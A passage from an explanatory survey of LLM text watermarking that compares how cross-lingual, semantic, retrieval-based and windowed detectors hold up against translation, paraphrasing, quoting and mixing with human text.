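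Al Ghanim, Xue and colleagues measured the effect in English, Arabic, Chinese and Indonesian in *Uncovering the Hidden Threat of Text Watermarking from Users with Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2025). Their benchmark appeared at the EMNLP conference later that year as *Evaluating the Robustness and Accuracy of Text Watermarking Under Real-World Cross-Lingual Manipulations*.

All four watermarks in the benchmark were easy to detect before translation. After translation, the AUC of the green-list mark fell as low as 0.55, for Arabic texts translated into English. The AUC of Unigram, a variant with one fixed green list for all contexts, fell to 0.57 between English and Arabic in both directions. Aaronson's keyed sampling became harder to detect in every language pair, which Al Ghanim and colleagues attribute to its four-token context.

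The fourth mark, X-SIR, was designed to survive translation. It puts words with the same meaning, such as "house", "maison" and "casa", into one cluster and treats them alike, so that a translated word can keep its colour. It did better, but translations into English were easier to detect than translations out of English, probably because the clusters grouped English words more consistently.

*Is Multilingual LLM Watermarking Truly Multilingual?* (Mohamed and Gubri, 2025) explains why such clusters can't cover most languages. A model's vocabulary contains many whole words from languages that were common in its training data, but it splits words from other languages into fragments. These fragments have no meaning of their own, so they can't join a cluster. In Hebrew, the worst case, only 0.13% of the dictionary words were single tokens. Adding dictionaries doesn't help if the model's vocabulary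 lacks the whole words.

Watermarks are harder to detect in some languages even before the text is paraphrased or translated. In unedited answers from the model that Sander and colleagues used to test TextSeal, detection was strongest in Arabic and Chinese and weakest in Japanese, at 51%. They suggest that the model has less choice at each token in Japanese.

### Translating back before checking

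If translation hides an English watermark, a checker can translate the text back into English. At best this produces a paraphrase of the original, so detection depends on how well the watermark survives the round trip. Detection AUCs were 0.93 to 0.98 after French round trips in tests by Liu and colleagues, while SynthID-Text lost much more.

Detection depends heavily on the quality of the translation. Han and colleagues also built SynGuard, which adds a signal based on meaning to SynthID-Text, and translated its texts into Chinese and back with two programs. The detector caught 68% of the texts translated by a small multilingual model, with a false positive rate of 7%, and 92% of those translated by Google Translate, with a false positive rate of 6%. A poor translator seems to change the wording more than translation requires.

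A checker also has to guess the text's original language. Mohamed and Gubri's detector, STEAM, can choose from 133 languages. It translates the suspect text into a few of them and scores each version. It then uses the scores, along with similarities in the languages' grammar and sounds, to predict which languages are worth trying next. After at most 20 attempts, it keeps the highest score.

The scores need adjusting for each language, because a few tokens can dominate a text. In the Tamil texts, for example, one fragment made up 21.5% of all tokens under Llama 3's vocabulary. If such a token is green, unmarked Tamil looks watermarked. STEAM therefore compares each score with the share of green tokens in 500 human texts in the same language, rather than with a fixed share such as 50%.

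Mohamed and Gubri generated 500 English texts with Aya-23, a multilingual model with 8 billion parameters, and translated them into 17 languages with Google Translate. The table gives averages over those languages, with detection rates measured at a 1% false positive rate.

| Method | Average AUC | Average detection rate | Lowest detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary green list | 0.70 | 19% | 7% (Bengali) |
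| Green list with shared clusters | 0.76 | 26% | 16% (Japanese) |
| X-SIR | 0.73 | 13% | 5% (Tamil) |
| STEAM | 0.98 | 57% | 46% (Korean) |

STEAM triples the detection rate of the ordinary green list without changing how the model writes, so a provider could apply it to existing texts. The detector still misses 43% of the marked texts, although its AUC of 0.98 is close to perfect.

A detector can have a high AUC and still miss many marked texts at a low false positive rate. Suppose there are 1,000 marked texts and 1,000 unmarked ones. Of the unmarked texts, 960 score below every marked text, and the other 40 score above the weaker half of the marked texts but below the stronger half. A random marked text then outscores a random unmarked one 98% of the time, so the AUC is 0.98. At a false positive rate of 1%, only 10 unmarked texts can score above the threshold, so the threshold has to be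 among the scores of the 40 higher-scoring unmarked texts. The weaker half of the marked texts is below that threshold, so the detector catches only 50% of marked texts.

STEAM's search probably contributes to this pattern. It also scores up to 20 versions of each unmarked text and keeps the best score, so some unmarked texts score high by luck. If the 20 scores were independent, the threshold for a 1% false positive rate would rise from a z of 2.3 to 3.3. The real increase should be smaller, because scores for versions of the same text are not independent.

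AUC is also unreliable for ranking detectors for this purpose. STEAM had an AUC of 0.97 on texts translated into Korean and detected 46% of them. The favoured-words mark had an AUC of only 0.89 after one paraphrase, but its detection rate was nearly the same, at 45%. Liu and colleagues may, however, have measured that AUC and detection rate on different paraphrases.

STEAM's AUC stayed above 0.94 in all nine combinations of three translation programs, including when the checker used a different program from the person who had translated the text. It fell further when the text had passed through two foreign languages, to an average of 0.88 and a low of 0.83. Mohamed and Gubri also removed English from the 133 languages and still got an average AUC of 0.97, which they attribute to related languages in the pool. But they also say, in their limitations, that STEAM performs only about as well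 as existing methods on unsupported languages, so this result needs confirmation.

The search also requires up to 20 translations for every text, which takes much more computation than counting green tokens once. Mohamed and Gubri did not design STEAM to deal with paraphrasing. If a Spanish editor reworks the translated honeybee paragraph before publishing it, translating it back into English won't recover the original wording of the sentences the editor changed.

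## Can text be recognised by its meaning after the words have changed?

After an editor reworks the Spanish version of the honeybee paragraph, few of the model's word choices remain, but the paragraph still makes the same points in much the same order. Software can compare meanings with sentence embeddings. An embedding is a list of several hundred numbers that a program called an encoder computes from a sentence, and sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. "The old queen leaves with half the colony" gets a list similar to that of "Half the bees depart with the former queen" and very different from that of a sentence about interest rates.

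Providers can use embeddings to recognise text in two ways. A semantic watermark steers the model towards sentences whose embeddings fit a secret pattern. With retrieval, the provider stores every output and later searches for the one whose embedding is closest to that of a suspect text, so the model's writing doesn't have to change.

### SemStamp

*SemStamp* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applies the green-list idea to whole sentences. It treats each sentence's embedding as a point in a 768-dimensional space.

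1. Three random planes cut the space into eight regions.
2. The region of the previous sentence seeds a random choice of two allowed regions. The planes and the encoder are secret and act as the key, so an outsider can't tell which regions are allowed.
3. The model writes a candidate for the next sentence. The software keeps it if its embedding is in an allowed region and not too close to any plane. Otherwise the model tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts.

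The detector checks how many sentences are in a region that the sentence before them allows. In unmarked text, about a quarter are.

A paraphrase moves a sentence's embedding slightly, which could put it in another region if it started near a plane, so the software rejects sentences whose embeddings are near a plane. Hou and colleagues also trained the encoder on pairs of sentences and paraphrases, so that it places each sentence close to its paraphrase.

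They then had GPT-3.5 paraphrase 200-token texts one sentence at a time. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector caught 34% to 55% of the paraphrases, depending on the type of text, compared with 17% to 27% for an ordinary green list. The watermark hardly affected how natural the text was, as measured by another language model, but generation took about 21 times as long. The model wrote an average of 13.8 candidates for each sentence it kept.

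A successor, *k-SemStamp* (2024), replaces the random planes with clusters of meaning found in a particular kind of text. The model then needs fewer attempts, but detection gets worse if the encoder was trained on a different kind of text.

### How one split sentence breaks the chain

Suppose the honeybee paragraph has eight sentences. Each sentence after the first should fall in a region allowed by the one before it, which gives seven links to check. The detector must require at least six valid links to keep false positives below 1%, because unmarked text has five or more 1.3% of the time.

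If an editor splits the fourth sentence in two, both halves have new embeddings. The links into the first half, between the halves and out of the second half now each have a 25% chance of being valid. Five of the original links remain, but the detector still needs six. The table shows the results of this and other edits.

| Edit | Links in the edited text | Links intact | Valid links needed | Chance of detection |
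|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 7 | 6 | 100% |
| One sentence split | 8 | 5 | 6 | 58% |
| Two neighbours merged | 6 | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| Two sentences split, far apart | 9 | 3 | 6 | 17% |
| Two neighbours swapped | 7 | 4 | 6 | 16% |

These figures apply when the edits are in the middle of the paragraph and every other sentence stays in its region. If the editor also rewords the other sentences, detection gets worse.

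Paraphrasing one sentence at a time mostly avoids this problem, but people and chatbots usually rewrite whole paragraphs. In *AliMark*, Li, Qu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-3.5 rewrite 500 texts, and most came back with a different number of sentences. In their tests on book summaries, the same kind of rewriting cut SemStamp's detection rate from 91% to 22%, at a false positive rate of 5%. Deleting a fifth of the sentences cut it to about 50%, even though the remaining sentences were unchanged.

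### Watermarks without a chain

AliMark replaces the chain with a fixed secret string of bits, divided into blocks of eight. The first sentence should carry the first block, the second sentence the second block, and so on. Each bit records which side of a secret plane the sentence's embedding is on. The model writes 64 candidates for each sentence, and the software keeps one that matches the most bits. If the bits were independent coin tosses, the 64 candidates would include a perfect match only 22% of the time, but one with at least seven correct bits 90% of the time.

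The detector reads the bits from the suspect text and aligns them with the secret string so that the total penalty is as low as possible. A wrong bit adds 1 to the penalty and a skipped block adds 8, so an inserted sentence adds 8 once and the sentences after it line up again. The detector also tries to undo edits by merging each pair of neighbouring sentences and splitting each sentence, one change at a time. For an eight-sentence text, this gives 16 versions including the original, and the detector keeps the best score. Each version undoes at most one split or merge, which limits how well the detector copes with heavy rewriting.

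After DIPPER or GPT-3.5 rewrote whole texts, AliMark's detector caught 29% to 60% of them at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 6% to 20% for SemStamp. These rates depend on having many candidates for each sentence. Reducing the number from 64 to 8 lowered detection of book summaries rewritten by GPT-3.5 from 67% to 30%, measured at a false positive rate of 5%.

*SAMark* (Huo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) removes the dependence on order completely. For each response, the software randomly picks one side of each of two secret planes, and every sentence has to be on the chosen sides. The detector isn't given the chosen sides, so it takes a majority vote among the sentences and then measures how strongly they agree. Reordering the sentences doesn't change this agreement, and splitting a sentence affects only that sentence.

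The software also gives priority to candidates that are far from both planes. Without this rule, detection after a strict paraphrase fell from 93% to 67%.

Huo and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-mini to rewrite whole texts while avoiding the original words and phrases. At a false positive rate of 1%, SAMark's detector caught 73% to 90% of the rewritten texts, depending on the model and the type of text. It caught 82% to 88% of texts translated into Chinese and back. These rates are high for texts of at most twelve sentences.

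SAMark's reliability on other kinds of writing is less clear. Eight unrelated sentences would all fall on the same side of each plane in only about one text in 16,000, but sentences in the same text are usually related. A human-written article only about honeybees might also lean to one side of each plane. A false positive rate measured on book summaries and web pages may therefore understate the rate for texts with a narrower subject.

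Confining a response to a quarter of the embedding space also makes the model more likely to repeat itself. SAMark therefore filters out candidates that are too similar to earlier sentences and rewards new vocabulary. These measures reduced the share of four-word sequences that were repeats from 29% to 5%.

The evidence on the quality of SAMark's text is mixed. For web texts written by a Mistral model, GPT-4.1-mini preferred the marked version in 82% of pairs and the unmarked one in 5%. But when it ranked the texts from all the watermarks together, it placed SAMark's slightly below the unmarked ones on average. For book summaries from the same Mistral model, the pairwise comparison was nearly even, at 48% to 45%.

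### Recognising a translation directly

The honeybee paragraph stays in Spanish, unlike text translated into Chinese and back into English. Sentence watermarks can fail on text left in another language if their encoder works mainly in English. *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (Schäfer, Pilaszewicz and Wunder, 2026) reports tests in which the k-SemStamp detector caught 24% of paraphrased texts but only 0.1% of those translated into German. SAMark and AliMark may have the same problem, since both use an encoder from the same family.

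Schäfer and colleagues' own scheme, dual-embedding watermarking, marks individual tokens but gives words with similar meanings similar scores. At each step, a multilingual encoder computes an embedding of the last three tokens. The software also looks up an embedding for each of the 32 most likely next tokens. It multiplies all of these by secret random matrices, which hides the pattern from outsiders while roughly preserving distances. It then adds a bonus to each candidate's raw score:

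b = λ × tanh(γ√n × cos θ)

Here θ is the angle between the scrambled embeddings of the candidate and the context, n is the number of dimensions (3,072), λ sets the strength of the watermark, and γ (0.5) controls how quickly the bonus levels off. For unrelated embeddings, √n × cos θ is usually between −1 and 1. With λ at 2.5, a value of 1 gives a bonus of about 1.2, which multiplies the token's odds by 3.2. Negative values give a penalty.

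If "hive" gets a large bonus in some context, "colony" probably does too, so replacing one with the other weakens the signal instead of erasing it. The same can apply to "colmena" if the model's embedding for the Spanish word is close to the English one. X-SIR, the cluster-based watermark from the previous section, uses a similar idea, but a word either belongs to a cluster or doesn't.

With λ at 2.5, the detector caught 54% of 200-token texts after GPT-4o-mini paraphrased them, 52% after translation into German and 30% after translation into French. SynthID-Text caught 42% after paraphrasing but only 2% to 3% after translation. Two older semantic schemes, ATW and SIR, caught more of the paraphrased texts than dual embeddings did (65% and 63%), but far fewer of the translated ones.

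Schäfer and colleagues set the threshold to give a 1% false positive rate on unmarked English texts. They warn that the rate may differ for German and French texts, so some of the apparent success could come from a threshold that is too low for those languages. They also tested only two target languages, both common in training data. Languages that the model splits into meaningless fragments would probably be harder, as they are for X-SIR.

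The stronger setting lowers the quality of the text. GPT-4o-mini chose the unmarked text over the marked text more often than the reverse, by 11 percentage points. At λ = 2 the margin was 5 points, but detection fell to 35% after paraphrasing and 44% after translation into German.

The table compares the schemes at a false positive rate of 1%. The SemStamp figures come from Huo and colleagues, who tested it alongside SAMark.

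| Watermark | After whole-text paraphrase | After translation | Cost of generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemStamp | 17–40% | 55–64% (Chinese and back) | 65 tokens written per token kept |
| AliMark | 29–60% | – | 64 candidates per sentence |
| SAMark | 73–90% | 82–88% (Chinese and back) | 47 tokens written per token kept |
| Dual embeddings | 54% | 52% (German), 30% (French) | 27% more time |

SAMark has the best detection rates, but the rows come from tests with different models, paraphrasers and text lengths. Even the same watermark can produce very different results in different studies. Hou and colleagues paraphrased texts with the program Pegasus and still detected 82% to 90% of them with an ordinary green list. Li and colleagues used the same program and a version of the same language model but detected 1%, which is no better than guessing. Pegasus rewrites one sentence at a time and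 tends to keep some of the original phrases, so the 1% result is probably due more to the settings than to green lists themselves.

Generating dozens of tokens for each one kept would also be hard to justify for a chatbot with many millions of users. Xu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-bit Text Watermark with LLM-based Paraphrasers*, mark a finished text instead. Two small paraphrasing models with slightly different styles rewrite its sentences, alternating in a secret pattern, and a classifier identifies which model wrote each sentence. This avoids the repeated sampling, but the user gets a paraphrase of what the main model wrote.

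### Searching stored outputs

Krishna and colleagues proposed retrieval in the same paper that introduced DIPPER. The provider converts each output into a list of numbers and stores it. To check a text, the provider converts it in the same way, finds the most similar stored output, and reports a match if the similarity is above a threshold. An exact copy scores 1, and a paraphrase scores somewhat less.

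They measured similarity in two ways, with embeddings and with BM25, a standard search-engine formula that scores texts by the words they share and gives rare words more weight. The queries were 300-token answers from three models after DIPPER's heaviest rewriting, and each database held 3,000 answers. At a false positive rate of 1%, BM25 found 96% to 98% of the paraphrases and embeddings found 85% to 88%, while a green-list detector found little more than half.

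BM25's advantage grew when the database contained three models' answers to the same questions. BM25 still found 95% of GPT-2's answers, but the embeddings found only 75%, because they had trouble telling apart answers that meant nearly the same thing. So the best results came from matching words rather than meanings. A paraphrase of the honeybee paragraph will probably still mention "swarm", "queen" and "scouts", and few other texts contain all three.

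For a translated text, the provider would have to translate it back first or use a multilingual encoder.

Krishna and colleagues also tested two larger databases of up to 15 million outputs, one in the style of old books from Project Gutenberg and the other in the style of Wikipedia. As the databases grew from 1 million to 15 million outputs, BM25's detection rate fell from 98.3% to 97.3% for the books and from 90.0% to 80.4% for Wikipedia. With 2 million stored outputs, BM25 found fewer than a quarter of the paraphrases when it had only the first 20 words, but most of them when it had around 50.

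No larger public test seems to have followed. Krishna and colleagues estimated that collecting a billion ChatGPT responses would cost $1 million, so in practice only providers have the data for a larger test. *Findings of the Counter Turing Test* (2026), an overview of the field, still lists retrieval among the effective defences against paraphrasing.

### False matches grow with the database

A popular chatbot produces far more than 15 million outputs. Suppose an unrelated human text has a one-in-a-billion chance of scoring above the threshold when compared with any given stored output, and that these matches are independent. With 15 million stored outputs, the expected number of false matches per query is 0.015, so the detector flags about 1.5% of human texts. With ten billion, the expected number is ten, and the chance of having no false match is about 1 in 22,000, so the detector flags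 practically every human text.

To keep the false positive rate at 1% with ten billion stored outputs, the chance of a false match with each one must be about one in a trillion. The provider has to raise the threshold for a match, which makes it miss more paraphrases.

A simple model gives a rough estimate of how many. Like the earlier estimates for SynthID-Text, it assumes that the scores of unrelated texts and of paraphrases follow bell curves of the same width. With 15 million outputs, a 1% false positive rate requires a threshold 6.1 standard deviations above the average score for unrelated texts, rising to 7.0 with ten billion outputs. The last two columns of the table use this model, fitted to the detection rates that Krishna and colleagues measured with 15 million outputs.

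| Stored outputs | Expected false matches at one in a billion | Chance per output needed for 1% false positives | Detection, books | Detection, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.001 | 1 in 100 million | 99% | 90% |
| 15 million | 0.015 | 1 in 1.5 billion | 97% | 80% |
| 1 billion | 1 | 1 in 100 billion | 90% | 58% |
| 10 billion | 10 | 1 in 1 trillion | 83% | 45% |

The model comes within one percentage point of both rates measured at 1 million, which is some reason to trust it, but ten billion is far beyond the sizes measured. Another search method could outperform BM25, which Krishna and colleagues used without adapting it to the task.

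Real databases could also produce more false matches than the model predicts, because their contents aren't independent. If 10,000 people have asked a chatbot why honeybees swarm, its database holds 10,000 similar paragraphs. A beekeeper's own explanation is far more likely to match one of those than to match a random output. Krishna and colleagues reply that longer texts on the same subject quickly diverge, and that the detector needs a close match with a single output, not with all of them together.

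They also suggest searching only the period in which someone could have generated the text. If a year of use produces ten billion outputs, a teacher who searches the two weeks of an assignment searches about 380 million. At the same threshold, the expected number of false matches per human text falls from 10 to 0.4, but the search would still flag about a third of human texts. The threshold therefore still has to rise, though by less than for the full year. But the outputs that most resemble an honest student's essay are the drafts that classmates requested for the same assignment, and the narrower search still includes them.

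The same problem arises for watermarks when each user has a separate key. *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* (2025) finds that some existing schemes produce far too many false positives when there are many keys or the text is short. With a single watermark key, by contrast, the false positive rate doesn't depend on how much the model has written.

### Objections to keeping records

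Some human writing gets into the database because a model reproduced it. If a chatbot recites the Gettysburg Address, a later search will attribute Lincoln's words to the chatbot. Krishna and colleagues suggest also searching the training data to recognise memorised text. The same misattribution can happen when someone asks a model to correct the commas in her essay, since the stored output is almost entirely her own work. Storing her prompt would reveal this, but would also keep more of her private writing.

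Storing outputs raises a serious privacy objection even if the prompts are not stored, because outputs can contain names, medical details or business plans that users typed in. Someone with access to the search could submit guesses about a person and learn from a match that a similar text exists. Krishna and colleagues propose that providers answer only yes or no, limit the number of queries, remove personal details and restrict access to trusted users such as teachers.

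A provider could also store a hash or an embedding instead of the text. A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the exact text, reveals little about a long output, but changing one comma produces a completely different hash. Hashes of short word sequences can match the parts that an editor left alone, but not a thorough paraphrase. An embedding retains much of the text's meaning, so it can match a paraphrase but protects privacy less well. Anyone who obtains it can test guesses about the text by comparing their embeddings with it.

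Embeddings don't necessarily save space either. Krishna and colleagues estimated in 2023 that ChatGPT's outputs would take up 5 terabytes a month, based on 2 billion visits with 500 tokens each. That is 2,500 bytes per visit, while an embedding of 768 four-byte numbers takes up 3,072. Rounding each number to one byte would reduce the embeddings to about 1.5 terabytes a month. Storage is cheap at this scale, and searching is manageable. Krishna and colleagues estimated that one query over a month of outputs would take 130 seconds on a laptop, and a provider can divide the work among many machines.

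Deleting records after a fixed period reduces the privacy risk, the storage needed and the number of false matches. But a provider that keeps records for only 90 days can help a teacher check this term's essays, not a court check a document from three years ago.

Repeated paraphrasing weakens retrieval as well. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) describes an experiment in which five rounds of paraphrasing reduced retrieval's detection accuracy by 75%. The survey points out that the rewrites may have lost the original meaning, and if they did, it isn't clear that the detector should have found a match.

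A provider has no record of text from a model that someone runs on their own computer. Most watermarks also fail in this case, because whoever runs the software can turn them off. Each provider can search only its own records, so a checker who doesn't know which chatbot might have written a text has to ask every provider. If five providers each have a false positive rate of 1% and their errors are independent, about 4.9% of human-written texts will falsely match at least one provider's records.

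## What happens when AI text is quoted in part or mixed with other text?

Quoting AI text in part or mixing it with other text can make its watermark undetectable, even when the wording stays intact. If a reviewer quotes one sentence of the honeybee paragraph, that sentence contains too few word choices to distinguish the watermark from chance. A journalist who pastes the whole paragraph into a longer article includes enough word choices, but most of the article's words are unmarked and add noise.

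### How short can a quotation be?

In the green-list example, 75% of the marked tokens are green and the average z-score is half the square root of the number of tokens. The quoted sentence has 25 tokens, and the average for marked sentences of that length is 2.5. At least 23 tokens would have to be green to reach the threshold of 4, which happens in about 3% of such sentences. The quotation also loses evidence at its start, because the first token's colour depended on the token before it, which the reviewer left out. With a four-token context, the first four tokens provide no evidence.

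Catching 95% of quotations takes about 120 tokens, or roughly 90 English words.

A lower threshold shortens this minimum but produces more false positives. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector would catch more than half of the 25-token sentences. But a 2,000-token article has about 80 such sentences, so a teacher who tested each one would have a 55% chance of flagging at least one in an article with no watermark.

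Tests of current watermarks give similar lengths. *TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) tested the successor to Meta's TextSeal on the first 100 and first 200 tokens of answers to everyday questions. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector caught 78% of the 100-token extracts and 97% of the 200-token ones.

Detection rates fall when the provider uses speculative decoding, which speeds up a large model by having a small one draft several tokens for it to check. In these tests, the large model added about a third of the tokens itself, after the drafts. Many earlier watermarks leave such tokens unmarked or mark them with a different key. TextSeal2 marks them with the same keys as the drafted tokens and still detected 67% of the 100-token extracts, compared with 48% for TextSeal and 36% for textGrain, OpenAI's watermark. Sander and colleagues tested their own rebuild of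 textGrain because its code isn't public, so OpenAI's version may do better.

The subject of the text affects detection even more than the method does. TextSeal2's detector identified 55% of answers to programming problems at 256 tokens, but only 41% of answers to competition maths problems at 2,048 tokens. A long quotation from a mathematical solution may therefore carry less evidence than a short one from a conversation.

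### How a long article dilutes the mark

The journalist's article has 2,000 tokens, 200 of them from the honeybee paragraph. The paragraph still contributes 50 more green tokens than expected by chance. But the standard deviation of the green count rises from 7.1 to 22.4, because the number of green tokens in the other 1,800 varies too. The average z falls to about 2.2, and a detector with a threshold of 4 would flag only about 4% of such articles.

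A checker can instead slide a 200-token window along the article and compute z at every position. When the window coincides with the paragraph, the average z is 7.1 again. But the article has 1,801 such windows, and any of them could exceed the threshold by chance. With the threshold still at 4, up to 5.7% of unmarked articles would have at least one window above it.

The checker can keep the false-positive rate for the whole article at the original 3 in 100,000 by dividing that rate by the number of windows, a method called the Bonferroni correction. This raises the threshold to about 5.5, which is slightly stricter than necessary because neighbouring windows share most of their tokens and so tend to score high by chance at the same time. The honeybee paragraph still passes the threshold about 95% of the time.

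The search therefore raises the minimum length of a detectable quotation from about 120 tokens to about 190. The length of the surrounding document matters much less. In a book of 100,000 tokens, the threshold would be 6.2 and the minimum about 230 tokens.

The checker seldom knows how long the marked passage is. *WaterSeeker* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the average z is highest when the window fits the passage exactly, because a longer window includes noise and a shorter one leaves out evidence. For the honeybee paragraph, windows of 100 and 400 tokens both give an average z of 5.0, which is below the threshold.

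### Searching for a passage of unknown length

In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed WinMax, which calculates a z-score for every window of every length and keeps the highest. In their tests, it beat the ordinary z-score only when 90% of the text was unwatermarked. It is also slow, since a 2,000-token article contains about two million windows.

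Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Identifying Watermarked Segments in Mixed-Source Texts*, test far fewer segments. Their detector divides the text into consecutive blocks of 32 tokens, then into blocks of 64, 128 and so on, and flags the document if any block tests positive for the watermark. Any watermarked passage of reasonable length contains a whole block at least a quarter of the passage's length.

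TextSeal's detector can also find several separate passages:

1. It lays windows of 64, 128, 256 tokens and so on over the document, each starting half a window after the last.
2. It adds up the token scores in every window and computes the exact significance of the most promising ones, giving more weight to tokens where the model had more choice.
3. It takes the most significant window as a marked region, sets the scores there to zero and searches the rest, for up to five regions.
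4. It compares the result for the whole document, the best single window and the best set of windows, after penalising each for the number of possibilities tried. It keeps the most significant of the three and corrects for having had three to choose from.

The table shows each search applied to the green-list example, with thresholds that keep the false positive rate for the whole article at 3 in 100,000.

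| Search | Tests | Threshold | Average z for the paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article at once | 1 | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| Every 200-token window | 1,801 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| Every window of every length | 2 million | 6.6 | 7.1 |
| Blocks, as in Zhao and colleagues | 119 | 5.0 | 4.4 to 6.3 |
| Half-overlapping windows, as in TextSeal | 113 | 5.2 | 5.7 to 6.3 |

The ranges depend on where the paragraph falls in the article. A paragraph that straddles a boundary between fixed blocks can go undetected. If the detector uses half-overlapping windows instead, a 200-token paragraph always contains a complete 128-token window, and that window's average is above the threshold.

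### Results in long documents

Pan and colleagues inserted marked passages of 100 to 400 tokens into Wikipedia texts of 10,000 tokens. Their detector, WaterSeeker, averages token scores over 50 tokens at a time, picks out stretches where the average is unusually high for the document, and tries exact start and end points only around those stretches. Zhao and colleagues inserted 300-token passages into documents of 3,000 tokens.

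| Test | Marked share | Whole document | Window search | False positives per document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, green list | 1–4% | 2% | 81% (WinMax), 79% (WaterSeeker) | at most 1.7% |
| Pan and colleagues, Aaronson's rule | 1–4% | 2% | 72% (WinMax), 70% (WaterSeeker) | at most 1.7% |
| Zhao and colleagues, green list | 10% | 60% | 91% | 3.4% |
| Zhao and colleagues, Aaronson's rule | 10% | 65% | 100% | 2.6% |

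WinMax took between 27 minutes and an hour per document, while WaterSeeker took less than two seconds, so the gain in speed seems well worth the small loss in detection.

Some false positive rates apply to a single window and others to the whole document, and the two can differ greatly. In one test with Aaronson's rule, Zhao and colleagues allowed a rate of 1% per block and flagged 36% of the unmarked documents. They also report that detection of a 300-token passage hardly changed as the document grew from 3,000 to 18,000 tokens. But they kept the same threshold throughout, so the longer documents had more chances of a false match.

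Sander and colleagues corrected for document length when they tested TextSeal. They placed a 400-token passage in Wikipedia text, and the whole-document test was no longer significant at the 1% level once the document reached about 4,000 tokens. The combined search still had a p-value below 0.0001 at 12,000 tokens, where the passage made up 3.3% of the document.

They then split the 400 tokens into equal fragments within 8,000 tokens of text. The search still worked with three fragments but not with five, which had only 80 tokens each. Shorter fragments carry less evidence, and the penalty for searching more combinations of windows grows quickly with the number of fragments. A document of that length has about 500 windows, so there are 21 million ways to choose three of them and 255 billion ways to choose five.

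Finding exactly where a passage begins and ends is a separate problem. Researchers measure success by dividing the number of tokens that the flagged and true passages share by the number of tokens in either. If both are 300 tokens long and the flagged passage is shifted by 33 tokens, the score is 0.8. Zhao and colleagues smooth the token scores and mark every token whose smoothed score is high enough. Their method scores between 0.57 and 0.86 on unedited passages. *Adaptive Testing for Segmenting Watermarked Texts From Language Models* (2025) instead looks for points where the text's statistical behaviour changes.

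Editing the passage makes it harder to find as well as harder to detect. In Zhao and colleagues' tests with Aaronson's rule, the overlap was 0.61 after they randomly deleted a fifth of the words and 0.09 after ChatGPT rewrote the passage.

### Text from several models

Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral all have text watermarks, so one document can contain several. Each company's detector recognises only its own.

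Suppose five companies' models each write 200 tokens of a 1,000-token report, all with watermarks as strong as the one in the example. Each company's detector would get an average z of 3.2 for the whole report and miss it about 80% of the time, even though models wrote every word. With a window search, each company would usually find its own fifth, but somebody would have to ask all five companies and combine their answers.

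A provider can also hold many keys, perhaps one for each customer or product. *Token-Level Attribution of Multi-Mode LLM Watermarks* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies how to decide which key, if any, marked each token. If a checker tests every key at a 5% false positive rate and reports the best match, it wrongly assigns a key to an unmarked token 9.8% of the time with two keys and 80.6% of the time with 32. A stricter threshold fixes this, but in a simple model with 32 keys, the checker keeps only 3.4% of the detection power it would have if the right key were known in advance.

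The solution uses the neighbouring tokens. If the tokens on either side match one customer's key, the detector makes it easier to assign the token between them to that key and harder to assign it to any other. In the mathematical model, the best possible rule of this kind assigns the wrong key to at most 5.13% of marked tokens.

### When one marked model rewrites another's text

Two watermarks can also interfere with each other when they affect the choice of the same words. In *Lost in Overlap*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2024) had a model write text with a green-list watermark and then had a model paraphrase it, either without a watermark or with a different one. The second watermark is "weak" or "strong" depending on how much it raises the odds of its favoured words. For a green-list watermark, the weak setting multiplies those odds by about 7 and the strong setting by about 150.

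| Second watermark | First mark detected | Second mark detected |
|---|---|---|
| No paraphrase | 99.9% | – |
| Paraphrase without a watermark | 71.7% | – |
| Green list, weak | 52.8% | 19.8% |
| Unigram, weak | 41.1% | 48.0% |
| SIR, weak | 3.4% | 90.1% |
| Green list, strong | 4.1% | 97.4% |
| Unigram, strong | 6.2% | 99.9% |

A paraphraser without a watermark can keep an original word whenever it fits, but a watermarked one also favours its own green words, about half of which are red on the first model's lists. The strong setting distorts the text far more than a commercial watermark is likely to, so the weak-setting results are a better guide to ordinary use. Luo and colleagues tested only watermarks that change the model's probabilities, so their results may not carry over to sampling methods such as SynthID-Text or TextSeal.

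Watermarks interfere with each other less in images and video than in text. *Signpost Watermarking* (Agarwal, Asnani and Collomosse, 2026) found that independently trained video watermarks can coexist with little interference, as earlier research had found for images. The paper also trained watermarks to coexist, so that one can indicate that another is present. Coexistence is probably easier there because a picture has millions of values that can be adjusted slightly, while a text has one word at each position. For text, the survey *Watermarking Techniques for Large Language Models* (2024) suggests putting different watermarks in different parts, such as the title, abstract and body. That would require the companies to coordinate, and it wouldn't help if a second model rewrote the whole text.

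### What a flag on the whole document leaves out

If a window search finds the honeybee paragraph, a detector that gives one verdict per document, as Mistral's does, will flag the journalist's article. The verdict is correct, since the article contains marked text, but a reader will probably take it to mean that a model wrote the article, when the journalist wrote nine-tenths of it. If the search misses the paragraph, the same reader may conclude that the journalist wrote everything.

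*Optimal Watermark Localization in Mixed-Source Large Language Model Texts* (2026) distinguishes between detecting whether a document contains any watermarked text, estimating how much of it is watermarked, and locating the watermarked passages. *Optimal Estimation of Watermark Proportions in Hybrid AI-Human Texts* (2025) covers the second task, which doesn't require locating the passages but can give a very imprecise estimate for a single article. The journalist's article has about 50 extra green tokens, which suggests that 200 tokens are watermarked. Even if the checker knows exactly how strong the watermark was, random variation alone gives a 95% range of roughly 1% to 19% of the article.

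A report on spans could be much more informative. For this article, it might state that tokens 861 to 1,060 match the provider's key, though the boundaries could be off by a few dozen tokens. It might add that the chance of a match this strong anywhere in an unmarked article of this length is about one in a billion. For the other 1,800 tokens, it should state that the search found no match and would miss about half of marked passages that are 120 tokens long. A missing mark doesn't show that a person wrote the text.

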